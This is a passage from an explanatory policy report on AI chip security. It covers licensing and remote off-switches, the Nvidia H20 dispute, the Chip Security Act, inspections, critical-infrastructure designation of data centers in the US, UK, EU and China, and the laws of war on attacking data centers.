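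Power cuts would become a bigger problem. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that chips can keep working if their connection to the authority fails. But a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, so after an outage every chip would need new licenses before it could work again. A site with 100,000 accelerators and 10,000 blocks in each would need a billion licenses, which 100 ordinary processor cores could sign in a few minutes. But if a disaster cut both the site's power and its network connection, undamaged hardware would stay off until someone restored the link or delivered the licenses on a drive.

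Spies could also use the outgoing random numbers to smuggle out data, because encrypted data looks just like random numbers. Petrie puts the numbers at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would produce 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes for the whole site at each renewal. If someone had tampered with the chips that send the numbers, spies could get a 2-terabyte model out in 125 renewals, or about two months at two renewals a day.

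Petrie gives no results from a manufactured chip and expects the design to take years to develop, with the support of a leading chip designer. Adoption could then be fairly quick. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate, if Nvidia added the blocks to every chip it sold, chips with the blocks would supply half of that computing power within 10 months.

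### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who, it said, considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

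A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made a broader argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that owners couldn't control and that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He accepted features like a phone's remote wipe, because they are optional software that the user controls.

The Chinese accusation is weak without evidence, and the regulator had a reason to steer buyers toward Chinese chips. Outsiders can't fully confirm Nvidia's denial either, because the design is secret and a hidden circuit is hard to find. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for its chips, so it could presumably write an update that disabled them. Unlike a remote switch, the update would work only if the owner installed it, but that may not do much to reassure a buyer who distrusts the American government.

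### Is a remote switch worth the risk?

Supporters of chip-level controls mainly want to deter smuggling. A buyer will pay less for a chip that may reveal its location, and very little for one that will stop working. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable checks could let the United States sell chips to more countries, because it would have less need to ban exports to places that smugglers use for transit.

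Phones offer some evidence that remote off switches can deter thieves. After Apple added an activation lock to the iPhone in 2013, officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by about 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York within a year. Other factors may have contributed to the drop. Locked phones also still have some value as parts. A lock on AI chips would probably work about as well against a gang that steals a truckload of servers to resell, but less well against a government willing to pay engineers to break it.

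Critics reply that a switch that can disable a smuggler's chips can also disable everyone else's. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to listen in. In 1994, an AT&T researcher, Matt Blaze, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center cites this flaw as proof that unauthorized people could get in through the backdoor, but the flaw is better evidence that owners will evade such controls than that hackers will exploit them.

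The critics are still right that the keys that sign licenses are a danger. A thief who stole them could unlock any number of chips, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to approve each license. The last precaution involves a trade-off. If three of five parties must sign, a thief has to steal three keys, but a saboteur needs to disable only three parties to stop all new licenses.

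These objections are much weaker against location checks. A program that reports a chip's position adds some risk, as any program with access to a server does, but it doesn't need the power to shut the chip down. Nvidia makes the same distinction, rejecting kill switches but requiring some customers to use its tracking software. The software is now harder to call optional, although a neocloud can still refuse it and buy its chips elsewhere.

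Off-switches are hard to justify for hardware that hospitals and banks depend on, because one successful attack on the licensing authority could do more damage than years of smuggling. They make more sense for large training clusters, where a few days' interruption does little harm, and for exports to buyers who could not otherwise get the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, supporters link the bill to the Super Micro charges, which prosecutors had announced a week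 before the vote.

The latest available text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), an amendment to the annual defense bill. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan and a sponsor of the Act, offered it on June 28. It would require the Commerce Department to report to Congress on possible methods within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and make them final within a year. Chips going abroad, or moving between or within foreign countries, would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.

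The term is much broader than it sounds. Regular on-site audits or inventories would count, and so would timed replies to a trusted server. An American company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad could simply certify that it still has them all. Huizenga's text would let the department accept a count instead of location tracking, although *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors.

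The amendment also lists measures that it does not direct the department to require, including a kill switch, a geofence that disables a chip outside a permitted area, and hardware changes for location checks. The list doesn't quite ban these measures, because it leaves the department's other powers intact. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States or to products not designed or marketed for data centers, so they might not cover some workstation cards that smugglers sell. The department could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

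Starting two years after enactment, the department would assess stronger methods every year and could make them compulsory. It would have to consider how easily someone could tamper with each method and at what cost, a sensible test given the $50 and $1,000 attacks.

The bill has advanced in a package with two other export-control bills. Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reproduces a July 15 report that the Senate would add all three to its version of the defense bill. The Senate had done so by November 11, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month amid a scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China, an allegation Beijing calls unfounded.

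On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the final defense package, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bills had changed very little. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text and the Act was not law. It will probably become law soon, since Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century. If the president signs it in December 2026 with Huizenga's deadlines intact, the final rules will be due in December 2027.

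### Sending an inspector instead

The Commerce Department will have to decide how far to trust signals from chips and how often to send people to check in person, two methods that fail in different ways.

| Method | What it can establish | Does it work on chips already sold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit and count | How many machines are present that day | Yes | Dummies, borrowed machines, too few inspectors |
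| Visit with signed replies | Which genuine chips are present that day | Yes, if they support attestation | The machines must be running |
| Timed replies over a network | That a chip is within a certain distance | Yes, if they support attestation and have a connection | Copied keys, chips that don't answer |
| Expiring license in firmware | That a running chip has permission | Possibly, with an update | One flaw may unlock many chips |
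| Embedded off-switch | That a running chip has permission | No | Years from production; depends on the authority's keys |

A visit works best when the inspector has a random sample of chips sign a fresh number, which dummies can't do. Suppose a company should have 10,000 accelerators and has secretly sent 500 to China. If the inspector picks 59 serial numbers at random, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of those chips will be missing. If only 50 are gone, the inspector has to test almost 600 for the same chance, which is still much less work than counting them all. To stop an owner from moving chips between sites ahead of the inspector, officials would have to check all the sites on the same day or use timed replies between visits.

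Inspectors are scarce, and they need the host country's cooperation. In the Super Micro case, the alleged smugglers moved $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks, so an annual visit could come months too late. An automatic check could run every day for very little money, and inspectors could use the results to decide where to go first.

A full count of a company's chips is possible but does not necessarily rule out diversion. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, has linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. At the price of a complete rack, that would be about 67,000 accelerators. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told reporters that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs. Even an accurate count establishes only where the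 chips were at the time. To rule out earlier diversion, Nvidia would have to match their serial numbers to everything Megaspeed had bought.

Neither a visit nor a timed reply can show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents accelerators in Malaysia gets the computing power without moving any hardware, and the chips pass every location check. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 as a first step toward closing this route. Officials will need cloud companies' customer records as well as the locations of their chips to enforce the rule.

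## Is AI hardware critical infrastructure in law, and what would that change?

The United States has no separate critical-infrastructure category for AI hardware, but most data centers count as part of the information technology sector. Britain named data centers critical national infrastructure in 2024, and European Union law puts security duties on companies that sell data center or cloud services. None of these measures brings armed protection or much money. In war, the legality of an attack on a data center depends on what the site does, regardless of how its government classifies it.

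### The American list

A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition names no industries. Presidents have listed the official sectors in policy documents, most recently in President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). Its 16 sectors are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industry, emergency services, energy, finance, food and agriculture, government services, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transportation, and water. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025, but CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reported in August 2026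 that there were still 16 sectors.

Data centers fall under the information technology and communications sectors. During the pandemic, CISA, the federal agency that coordinates critical infrastructure protection, listed data center operators among the essential workers in those sectors. But the substation that feeds a site belongs to the energy sector, and the local waterworks belongs to the water sector, so one AI campus may depend on four sectors with three lead agencies.

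The list of critical infrastructure sectors is so broad that being on it is no great distinction. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Critical Risks*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, points out that the sectors include perfume makers, casinos and 2.1 million office and retail buildings. By CISA's figures, three of the sectors account for more than half of the American economy. Mittelsteadt explains that officials defined the sectors so broadly because they built the system after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to collect and share information about threats, and Congress began to attach regulation to it only later.

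### What the administration and CISA say

The Trump administration has called data centers critical infrastructure without designating a sector for them. Its cyber strategy of March 2026 lists them among the infrastructure to protect, alongside telecommunications and water utilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The strategy omits the mandatory security requirements that its 2023 predecessor had proposed for some sectors. In the opening letter of the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, Trump vows that no adversary will be able to "hold America at risk".

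CISA published its own 10-page strategy, *CISA 2030*, in October. It mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* describes plans to use AI in defending infrastructure and to help owners deal with attackers who use it. The strategy seems to come closest to treating AI as something to protect where CISA promises to coordinate work on securing new technologies, which Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) describes as "including superintelligence and quantum computing". CISA gave itself 180 days to submit a plan for carrying out the strategy, so the details should arrive in about April 2027.

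CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as a capability that infrastructure makes possible, but says "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", citing data centers and communications as examples. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he also wants to stop treating whole industries as critical and focus on the systems whose loss would do the most harm. Under that approach, a large cloud site might receive much attention and a small research cluster none, which makes more sense than giving both the same label.

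### What a designation brings in the United States

An industry designated as critical infrastructure gets a lead agency, known as a sector risk management agency, that assesses its risks and works with its companies. CyberScoop reports that companies can also get threat intelligence, security software and help recovering from attacks, often for free. Data center operators can already seek much of this help as information technology companies, so a new sector would mainly bring more specialized attention.

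Some help doesn't depend on designation. CyberScoop reported in February 2026 that CISA was discussing a center for sharing information about AI threats. In July, the Department of Homeland Security set up ANCHOR-CI, a forum where officials and infrastructure owners can discuss threats. It replaced a council that the administration had "abruptly terminated" in March 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. CISA's director can also use ANCHOR-CI to add individual companies to existing sectors.

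Designation as critical infrastructure doesn't provide military guards, allow private guards to shoot down drones or pay for spare transformers. Congress would have to provide the money and any new powers. Designation by itself doesn't set security standards either. Gas pipelines were critical infrastructure for years before the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, but the government imposed binding cybersecurity rules on their operators only after the attack.

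Other federal rules apply to data centers whether or not they are critical infrastructure. The law firm WilmerHale's guide *Data Center Security* (2026) lists government review of foreign investors and of land purchases near military bases, limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls. None of these rules would make an owner protect its chillers or plan for a long power cut.

### Britain, the European Union and China

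Britain designated data centers critical national infrastructure on September 12, 2024, its first addition to the list since 2015. The government promised a team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordination with the emergency services during an incident. The designation was a policy decision and put no legal duties on operators.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, would impose legal duties on data center operators. As introduced, it covers data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own computing. Every large AI site would qualify. Operators would have to register, manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them. Ministers could also order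 an operator to act when national security is at risk. Even after Parliament passes the bill, most of the duties would need further regulations before they applied.

The EU relies mainly on the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. It applies to medium-sized and large providers of cloud and data center services. They must protect their computer systems and the physical surroundings against all hazards. The directive's preamble includes theft, fire, power failure and unauthorized entry among these. Providers must also check their suppliers' security and keep backups, and senior managers can be liable for failures to comply.

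NIS2's preamble excludes data centers that a company owns and runs only for its own use. An AI developer that trained its models in its own building might therefore escape the data center rules, although another service it sells could still bring it under the directive. A developer that rented the same machines from a cloud company would be using a regulated site, even though the harm from an attack could be much the same.

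The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive looks better suited to preventing sabotage, since it requires operators to prepare for terrorism and natural disasters, with fences, staff checks and alternative suppliers. But Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from these duties because NIS2 already covers it. Digital infrastructure is still one of the directive's 11 sectors, in which governments had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Member states may set stricter national rules, and may also give critical entities money where the public interest justifies it, subject to state aid limits.

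China's State Council issued regulations on "critical information infrastructure" in 2021. They cover important networks and systems in fields such as telecommunications, energy, transportation, finance and defense that could seriously harm national security or the public if damaged. The regulations don't name AI data centers. Regulators in each field decide which systems qualify and notify the operators, so outsiders can't look up whether a given AI cluster is on the list. Operators must set up a security department, vet key staff and test their systems every year. In return, the regulations require energy and telecommunications companies to give priority to keeping other critical systems running, a more concrete benefit than most American companies get.

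The Chinese label also affects what hardware an operator can buy. Operators must prefer "secure and trustworthy" products and submit for review any purchase that might affect national security. In May 2023, China's internet regulator barred these operators from buying products from the American memory maker Micron, saying a review had found serious security problems. If Beijing put AI clusters on the list, it could use the same procedure against Nvidia.

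| Place | Which AI data centers does the law cover? | Deadline for reporting a serious cyber incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most, as part of information technology | 72 hours, once CISA's final rule applies | No fixed fine; CISA can demand the information and go to court |
| Britain (bill as introduced) | 1 megawatt and above; 10 megawatts for an owner's own use | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | £17 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover for disobeying a minister's national security order; £17 million or 4 percent for breaking the ordinary security and reporting duties |
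| European Union | Medium-sized and large providers that serve customers | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report a month later | At least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover |
| China | Those that regulators have identified | One hour | 10 million yuan |

Britain and the EU have gone further than the United States in regulating operators, although the United States has far more AI hardware. But the British and EU rules mostly concern computer security, so a company could comply with all of them and still have a building destroyed by a drone.

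### The case for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to create an AI sector by memorandum. The sector would include data centers, chip designers, chip factories, companies that develop models, and the services that deliver AI to users. It would also include power lines and fiber links built for AI data centers.

The group bases its argument on four tests that CISA proposed for new sectors after Congress asked for a review in 2021. A sector's members must perform a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave important risks unmanaged, and the sector must stand to benefit from coordination.

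The last test is the easiest for AI hardware to pass. Two rival companies may each have a backup fiber line without knowing that both lines run through the same trench, where one storm or digging accident could cut both. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that fiber, power lines and roads often share routes. A lead agency could map such weak points across companies, which no single owner can do. It could also identify the few "systemically important entities" that should get help first, and ask intelligence agencies for regular assessments of threats to AI.

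AI hardware less clearly meets the test of debilitating harm, since hospitals and utilities could mostly keep working without AI, though not without the cloud. The group's main reply is that many organizations rely on the same few models, so a flaw in one could cause failures in many places at once. That is a good reason to watch the models closely, but an attack on one data center wouldn't spread this way, because copies of the model elsewhere would be unaffected.

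The claim that AI faces threats that no other sector faces has the same problem. The examples given are poisoned training data, theft of model weights and copying a model by querying it repeatedly, which are all threats to models. Threats to hardware, such as drones, transformer fires and hacked cooling systems, apply just as much to ordinary cloud sites. The case for a separate sector is therefore stronger for AI companies' models than for their hardware.

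### Would a new sector add anything?

Opponents of a new sector can cite the White House's 2024 decision not to create one for space systems. A think tank that continues the work of a congressional cybersecurity commission had proposed the sector in 2023, because adversaries had attacked space systems and many other industries depended on them. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense. They also rejected a sector for the bioeconomy, meaning industries based on biology, because its risks were not unusual enough.

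Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI differs from space, which officials declined to make a critical infrastructure sector, because agencies already regulated space systems and none has comparable authority over AI. This is true of AI models, but data centers already have a lead agency, CISA. The group also stresses how deeply AI has spread into finance, energy and government, but officials said much the same about space when they made that decision.

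Choosing the lead agency could take years. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because it already manages eight sectors. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that agencies would fight over the role, since the Commerce and Treasury Departments now have more say over AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk center, expects companies such as OpenAI and data center operators to become critical infrastructure eventually. But he warned against telling a new sector to work like the existing 16, because those are "all over the place".

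CISA may also lack the capacity to take on more work. It lost about a third of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. It had roughly 3,300 employees before that, so the 600 or so people it plans to recruit would replace only about half of those who left. By September 2026, at least 250 candidates had tentative offers. Supporters could reply that a new sector would give Congress a reason to pay for more staff, but Congress could add the duty without funding it. GAO, Congress's audit office, has already found that Homeland Security's guidance for assessing AI risks in each sector didn't have agencies fully measure either the likelihood of an attack or the harm it could do.

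### What would it cost companies?

The burden on companies depends on which legal duties come with designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation says designation would make AI companies report cyber incidents under CIRCIA, a 2022 law. This is uncertain because, as Mittelsteadt notes, the law applies to sectors "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", a 2013 document that lists no AI sector. However, the rule that CISA proposed in 2024 would cover almost any company in the existing sectors that is too large to count as a small business, so most owners of large AI sites would have to report even without a new sector.

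Reporting is also cheap. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, or around $400 a year for each of about 316,000 organizations. The group also wants binding security standards, which would cost far more. It asks Congress to have CISA set up a task force to inspect AI data centers and develop enforceable rules for their buildings, computers and staff.

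Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data-recovery company Rubrik, supports designation but opposes using it as a "regulatory hammer". In a commentary for SC Media, he argues that detailed checklists go out of date quickly and that companies may treat them as the most they need to do. He prefers targets for how fast a company can recover, an approach that could benefit Rubrik's business. He has a point about checklists, because a target such as restoring essential services within a day would still make sense after a site changed its equipment, and an inspector could test it in an exercise. But a company can restore data in a day and still wait two years for a transformer, so a recovery target alone would do little for hardware.

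### Private benefits and public opposition

Designation could also become a way to help some very rich companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting the lead agency coordinate financing, faster permits and priority access to scarce equipment. Some of this help would disadvantage neighbors and other buyers.

Supporters of government help can reply that water companies and banks are also private, and the government helps protect them because their failure would hurt the public. This argument is persuasive for a cloud region that runs payments and hospital records, but less so for a cluster training a new chatbot. The government could limit help to services the public needs immediately, and require companies to spend their own money on security before receiving that help.

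The effect on protest is harder to judge. More than a dozen states have raised penalties for trespassing on or damaging critical infrastructure, mostly after the pipeline protests of 2016 and 2017. Under Oklahoma's law, a person who enters such a site intending to damage it faces a fine of at least $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A group that conspired with the trespasser can be fined ten times as much. Each law has its own list of facilities, so designating AI as a federal critical infrastructure sector would not automatically extend these laws to data centers, but it would give state lawmakers an argument for doing so.

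Secrecy may increase as well. Since 2002, security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about critical infrastructure has been exempt from public records requests. There are good reasons to keep a site's weak points secret, but a company may be tempted to label more of its information as security-related than it should. The exemption doesn't cover records that other agencies obtain independently, such as water permits.

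Boguslaw's fear that designation would increase the monitoring of critics is reasonable. But police in Philadelphia listed lawful protest as a warning sign even though AI had not been designated a critical infrastructure sector, so refusing the designation would not stop such monitoring. Congress or the president could instead forbid agencies and companies to use the new channels to share information about people who have only protested or criticized a site.

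### When is a data center a lawful target?

The laws of war divide objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. The main treaty text, Article 52 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia, Ukraine, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates have joined the protocol. Iran and the United States signed but never ratified it, though the basic test also binds them as customary law.

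A data center that runs an army's targeting software clearly contributes to military action, unlike one that hosts only shop and newspaper websites. "Purpose" means intended future use, so a site built for an army could qualify as a military objective before it opens. But the military advantage of attacking it has to be definite, so a state that bombed a training cluster because its next model might someday help an enemy would have a weak case unless it had good evidence of a planned military use.

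The United States reads the first condition more broadly than most other countries. It counts objects that sustain a war economically, and it bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks on that basis. Under this reading, a data center that earned a large part of an enemy's income might be a target even if no soldier used it. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many legal scholars reject this view because almost any profitable business could then qualify.

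Most large data centers serve many customers, and the law has no separate category for mixed use. If an army uses 2 percent of a site's servers for something important, the building can become a military objective even if the rest serve civilians. An attacker must still do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, for example by disabling one hall instead of burning the whole site. If there is doubt about an object that civilians normally use, the protocol requires the attacker to presume it is civilian. Cloud computing makes targets hard to check, because encrypted military work looks much like any other work and can move to another city within minutes.

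That mobility also affects the second condition, because destroying a site might give the attacker no definite advantage if the army's software would restart elsewhere almost immediately. An army that spreads its computing over several regions may weaken the legal case for attacking any one of them, but it also gives an attacker a reason to suspect them all. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping military work at separate sites. The protocol asks them to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible.

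### How much civilian harm is too much?

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no fixed ratio, and lawyers judge the commander's decision on the information reasonably available beforehand, not on how many people died.

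If a data center hosts both an air-defense system and the patient records of 20 hospitals, a commander planning to attack it has to consider the technicians in the building and any patients likely to die because doctors can't see their records. Most experts accept that such indirect harm counts if it is foreseeable. A blocked bank card or a lost day of trading generally doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm. Much of the disruption from the Gulf and Yandex strikes was financial loss or inconvenience like this, so it would count for little in the legal assessment, although it affected far more people than the blasts did.

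Legal experts disagree about whether erasing data counts as damage to a civilian object. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" in the legal sense, so erasing a company's records would not in itself count as such damage. The Red Cross argues that essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, needs the same protection as paper files. On either view, a drone that burns a server owned by a civilian customer destroys an object.

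Retaliation doesn't make a civilian data center a lawful target, because the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine therefore can't justify the attacks on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes, and would have to rely on what the sites did for Russia's military. Russia's claim that the Ukrainian data centers handled military intelligence would be a legal reason to attack them if it were true of each site, but a wish to cut off the public's internet access would not.

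All of these rules apply only once a war is under way. In peacetime, the United Nations Charter forbids one state to use force against another except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. A rival's progress in AI is not an armed attack, so the physical strikes in Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of mutual sabotage would usually be illegal. Covert sabotage that destroyed hardware might break the same rule.

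A national designation doesn't change these tests. It doesn't protect a data center that an army is using or make a civilian one a target, though an attacker might quote official statements about AI's military importance to support its case. Designation matters a little more in peacetime. In 2015, UN members endorsed a voluntary norm against cyber operations that intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, and each country decides for itself which infrastructure that is. A government that designated AI data centers would be telling other countries that it considers them covered, but the norm carries no penalty for a state that ignores it.
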